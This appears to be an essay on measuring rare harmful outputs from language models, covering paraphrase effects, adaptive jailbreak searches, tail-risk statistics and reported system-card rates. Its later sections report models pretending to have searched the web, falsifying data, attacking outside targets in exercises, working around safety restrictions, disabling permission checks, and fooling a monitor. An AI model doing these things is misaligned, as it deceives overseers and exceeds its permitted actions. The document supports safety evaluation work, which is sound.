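People can greatly change a request's elicitation probability just by rewording it, without trying to attack the model. Angell and colleagues tested 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, the kind that different users might type. They report full results for two randomly chosen requests, one for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

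| Model | Gender request, original | Gender request, worst rewording | Xenophobia request, original | Xenophobia request, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 in a million | 0.14% | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 0.02% | 45% |

The largest of these changes with a non-zero starting point is a factor of 300 million, for Phi-4 on the gender request. The true factor is probably smaller, because the very low figures are unchecked importance-sampling estimates, which are probably too low for the reasons given earlier. The high figures are fairly secure, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings agreed with them. Of the low figures, only Qwen's 0.02% is high enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary samples. Its rise to 45% is a factor of about 2,000, which is still a very large effect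 for a paraphrase.

Picking the worst of 25 rewordings can't explain the change by itself, because the worst can be at most 25 times as risky as the average. If Phi-4's worst rewording of the gender request has a probability of 0.15%, the average over the 25 must be at least 0.006%. That is 12 million times the estimate for the original wording, so the original was a poor sample of the ways people might ask.

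A tester can fix that part of the problem by putting many wordings of each request in the input distribution. Those would have included the risky ones, and the estimate would have been much less sensitive to how the next user phrases a request. The estimate would still not cover someone who invents a wording unlike any of the paraphrases.

### Searches that learn from each try

The formulas for repeated tries assume that a request's elicitation probability is the same on every try. Kazdan and colleagues state that this excludes attacks that use the results of earlier tries. In such an attack, the thousandth try may be far more likely to succeed than the first, and a curve fitted to the first hundred tries does not account for that increase.

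The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an automated search called Shade and reports both the share of single attempts that produced a harmful response and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Single attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. With repeated attempts, the search succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios involving biological and chemical requests, but in most scenarios in the other domains, which include cyberattacks and influence operations.

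A made-up example shows how both can be true. If a search makes 2,000 attempts at each of 100 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each of 60 scenarios, its success rate per attempt is 0.03%, but it has broken the model in 60% of the scenarios. The report advises reading the per-attempt rate as a measure of how often an attack succeeds, not of whether the model can be broken at all, because the search deliberately explores many unproductive paths. The rate is not an elicitation probability, and a developer could halve it just by making the search more wasteful.

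Published defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in material a model reads. A success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks is valid for that set. Once attackers can adapt to the defence, the input distribution depends on the defence, and the measured rate no longer applies.

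*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measured how the success of four families of attack grows with the computing power an attacker uses. The results fit a curve that rises and then levels off, and some families used computing power more efficiently than others. The level stretch could reflect either the model's final resistance or the limit of that family of attack, and the two can't be distinguished from these data.

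### Estimating the risk from a stated attacker

A tester can't estimate the probability that an attacker succeeds without specifying the attacker. This includes the program or people doing the searching, what they know about the model, and what they see after each try. The tester also has to specify the harmful result they want, the grader, and the number of tries or amount of computing power. Estimating the probability that one complete search succeeds within that limit is then an ordinary estimation problem.

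Each complete search counts as a single sample, however many tries it contains. If 30 independent searches all fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a search succeeds is about 10%, even if each search made 10,000 tries. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failed searches, or 3 million answers. These bounds assume the searches are independent, but 30 runs of one program against the same scenario may all miss the same weakness. They also give no information about a different program.

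The forecasting methods for repeated tries may still work when each try is a complete search. If an attacker restarts the search from scratch each time, each restart against a given scenario has the same chance of success, so the tester could fit a Beta distribution to the results of the searches. I know of no published test of this.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* suggests that such an estimate would become outdated as attacking models improve. In more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target, more capable models were better attackers. A developer who measures risk with today's best attacking model therefore has an estimate for that attacker and budget, and has to repeat the searches when a stronger attacker appears, even if the target hasn't changed.

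## How should a tail estimate be checked, reported and used in a decision?

Nobody can confirm a one-in-a-billion estimate before release, even when the input distribution, grader and attacker are specified. But a tester can check whether the same procedure would have worked for a shorter extrapolation, where the prediction can be compared with data already collected.

### Forecasting data that already exist

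Suppose a tester has 100,000 scored outputs. In a backtest, the tester pretends to have far fewer.

1. Split the outputs at random into 100 batches of 1,000.
2. Fit the tail to one batch, using a rule for the threshold chosen in advance.
3. Use the fit to forecast how often outputs pass the levels that the full set passes once in 1,000, once in 3,000 and once in 10,000 outputs.
4. Repeat for the other 99 batches.
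5. At each distance, record the typical error, and record separately how many forecasts were too low and by how much.

Evaluations should count underestimates separately, because overestimates can cancel them out in an average. If half the forecasts are ten times too high and half are ten times too low, the average error on a logarithmic scale is zero, but half the forecasts make the model seem safer than it is.

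Sampling error alone makes forecasts worse with distance, at a known rate. If the tail is exactly exponential and the tester fits its scale to k exceedances, the typical error is roughly a factor of

exp(L/√k),

where L is the natural logarithm of how many times rarer the event is than an exceedance. With 50 exceedances, that is a factor of about 1.4 for an event ten times rarer, 2.7 for one 1,000 times rarer and 7 for one a million times rarer. If the measured errors grow much faster, the tail probably doesn't have the assumed shape. A steady drift to one side is also a warning. When Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between red-teaming models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the forecast.

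Forecasts for the largest deployments get the fewest checks. Jones and colleagues divided their prompts into as many non-overlapping pairs of test and deployment sets as would fit. With 100,000 prompts for a substance, they could check nine forecasts from 100 prompts to 10,000, but only one from 1,000 to 90,000. Neither is enough to validate an upper bound. Showing with 95% confidence that a bound fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 independent forecasts without the bound failing, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

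No backtest can check the extrapolation from the rarest level in the data to the catastrophe. If a kind of failure is missing from all 100,000 outputs, it is also missing from every batch drawn from them, so the forecasts can match the full set perfectly without accounting for that failure.

### Two ways to calculate an interval

The profile likelihood, which gave the better interval for the rainfall data, also works for the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose k of n outputs exceed the threshold u, and a catastrophe is a score above s. For a candidate probability P₀ and a given shape ξ, only one scale makes the probability of a catastrophe exactly P₀:

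σ = ξ(s − u) / ((k/(nP₀))^ξ − 1).

For each candidate, the tester tries many values of ξ, each with its matching σ, and records the highest log-likelihood. The 95% interval consists of the candidates whose highest log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum over all generalized Pareto distributions. (The 1.92 is half the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.)

The bootstrap replaces this calculation with resampling. From 10,000 outputs, the tester draws 10,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the tail and recalculates the probability. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated probabilities form the interval. The highest-scoring output, like any other, is missing from about 37% of the rounds, so the results show how much the estimate depends on it. But no round can include a score higher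 than the highest in the original sample.

Both methods assume that the fitted family is right. If it isn't, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, more data will only shrink the interval around the wrong number.

A tester can reveal some of the missing uncertainty by refitting with other reasonable choices, such as a higher threshold, ξ fixed at zero or a different scale. In the worked Gumbel-tail example, switching to the logit scale changed the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 50%. Reporting only the sampling error for one scale would hide that difference.

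### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the statistical model is valid. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is invalid, in which case the probability is one in 10,000. That possibility adds 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the reported figure. The next table shows the total for other values, in catastrophes per billion outputs.

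| Chance that the model is invalid | Risk if invalid is 1 in a million | Risk if invalid is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 101 |
| 1% | 11 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 101 | 10,001 |

Lowering the reported estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would reduce each number by about 1. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from physics, in which a scientist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

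Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. For a tail estimate, the theory is secure because mathematicians have proved the limit theorems. The model is much less secure. It includes the choice of threshold, the assumption that the tail has a single source, the input distribution and the grader. Calculation errors are also common. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying. Research on rare outputs has had such errors too, including the wrong sign in the Gumbel-tail paper and the faulty public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that they had registered one misbehaviour rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of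 267.7. Given these errors, a 1% chance of a serious flaw looks optimistic.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is high. The safety case for an earlier collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed its destruction. They corrected the limit to one in a trillion, which was lower than the original. Allowing for uncertainty can in principle raise or lower an estimate, but when the estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher.

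### Are the corrections just guesses?

The corrected estimate can be criticized as guesswork because nobody knows the chance that the model behind the estimate is invalid, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues agree that these values can't be known accurately. They suggest working backwards to find what someone would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. If the limit is one in a billion and the model has a 1% chance of being invalid, the risk in that case must be below one in 10 million. A developer who can't defend that belief can't claim to have met the limit, however small the calculated probability.

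The share of backtests that missed badly gives a rough lower limit on the chance that the extrapolation model is invalid. If the extrapolation fails but the sampling was sound, the rule of three still applies, so 10,000 samples without a failure limit the risk to 3 in 10,000. If the chance of an invalid model is 10%, this case adds at most about 30 in a million to the overall risk. That limit does not hold if the test prompts were unlike those in use or the grader missed failures.

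A developer who leaves these numbers out and uses the reported figure unchanged is still guessing, because that in effect sets the chance of a flaw to zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

A tester should therefore report the limit from sampling alone next to the extrapolated estimate, so that readers who doubt the extrapolation can still use the limit. In the worked example with 10,000 outputs, the rate is below 300 in a million with 95% confidence if the samples are representative and the grader is accurate. If the generalized Pareto fit also holds out to the catastrophic score, the rate is between 4 in ten billion and 23 in a million. The tester should also report the input distribution, the definition of the event, every threshold tried and the backtest results.

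### From a rate to a number of events

At a failure rate of one in a billion and 4 billion answers a day, a developer should expect four catastrophes a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 98%.

When the rate p is uncertain, the expected number of catastrophic outputs depends on the mean of p, which can be far above the median. Suppose p lies between 4 in 10 billion and 23 in a million, and its logarithm is equally likely to be anywhere between the logarithms of those limits. The median is about one in 10 million, but the mean is 2.1 in a million, 22 times higher. Over a billion answers, the expected number is about 2,100 instead of 96. A safeguard is worth having if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost, so a developer who calculates that harm from the median will reject some worthwhile safeguards.

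The expected number of catastrophes does not fully describe the risk when failures are correlated. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share the same flaws. For example, suppose that every answer from one model has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. A second model has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw that causes a catastrophe once in a million answers, and is otherwise safe. The two models have the same average risk.

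| Over a billion answers | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Number, if any occur | Usually 1 or 2 | About 1,000 |

If harms add up, the two models are equally bad. If a thousand simultaneous incidents would overwhelm the people who have to respond, the model with the possible shared flaw is worse. But if one catastrophe would be as bad as a thousand, that model is much safer.

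The number of failures before a developer can respond also depends on their timing. A developer who sees four failures a day and needs two days to withdraw the model can expect about eight in total. If the same date or news event triggers failures in all copies, as with the model that behaves well until 2032, they may all fail before anyone can respond.

Having copies of a model check each other also works less well when they share flaws. If a model approves a dangerous action 1% of the time and two copies err independently, both will approve it once in 10,000 times. If the wording of the request causes the error, both copies will make it together, and they will both approve the action close to 1% of the time.

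### A forecast that developers checked after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested forecasts of misbehaviour against real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. Graders then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

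When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But in the main test, on GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which rates would change that much.

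The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses a web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Across three releases, 18 of their 27 published forecasts for disallowed content were also below the measured rate, and 8 were above it.

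The study also derives an upper bound on the frequency of any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. The researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers and found no new kind. If a new kind occurred in 0.00286% of answers, they would expect to see it 20 times, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times would be 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds, the chance that any of them was that common and still appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

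This bound of about 29 in a million assumes that there are no more than ten new kinds and that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten times. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common. The data were collected after release and exclude business customers and conversations with attached files. If the bound held for 4 billion answers a day, it would still allow about 114,000 cases daily. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky cases and correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does, but they haven't tried it.

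Outsiders can run a less accurate version. Replacing recent private conversations with public WildChat ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Rates in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety results, includes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It rated 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is 0.043% to 0.088%.

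Neither model received a rating of 4, the card's rating for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of that rating is about one in 18,000 tasks. This bound applies only to behaviour that the monitor can recognise in simulated work. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

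Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. Apollo considers low rates like this weak evidence about the model's alignment, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated security exercises. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. This small change in the input distribution lowered the rate by a factor of 30.

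Anthropic reports rates from monitoring its models during internal use. Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists some dishonest behaviours at below 0.0002%, or 2 in a million. These rates count behaviour that the monitoring caught, so they don't give an upper bound on the rate of behaviour that it missed or that had not yet occurred.

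Developers also express overall risk through verbal ratings and capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the alignment risk of a related model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. That threshold depends on what a model can do, so a low estimated failure rate would not remove it from the category.

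### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation limits each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft to a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit came from an estimate that aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The goal was to reduce this to less than one, and dividing that goal among an assumed 100 or so such conditions gives the limit for each.

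European aviation guidance, as quoted by the training company Sassofia (2024), calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a rate of one failure per billion flight hours gives 0.1 expected failures. A chatbot that gives 4 billion answers a day reaches 100 million answers in 36 minutes. A developer who accepted one failure per billion answers would therefore be accepting four failures a day on average.

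Engineers can't fly a billion hours to check the target, so they measure the failure rates of components and calculate how often dangerous combinations would occur. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide in about one hour in 10 billion. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both, the rate is one in 10 million, 1,000 times higher. The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't let designers simply assume that failures are independent. Its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells them to assume further failures on the same flight unless they show that the combination is extremely improbable, and *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022) has a section on failures with a common cause.

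A developer could use the same approach for a model and a monitor that checks its actions. If the model attempts a catastrophe once in a million answers and the monitor misses 1% of attempts, the chance of an undetected attempt is one in 100 million per answer, provided the two failures are independent. But the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation shows how one false belief can make both the model and the monitor fail. The developer would therefore have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the model's own failures, which provide the fewest examples to test.

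Aviation's numerical method helps least with software and sabotage. The definitions quoted by Sassofia (2023) exclude sabotage from the outside events that the analysis covers, and they describe qualitative controls, rather than a measured failure rate, as the means of developing safe software. Both limits matter for language models, which are software that people deliberately try to break.
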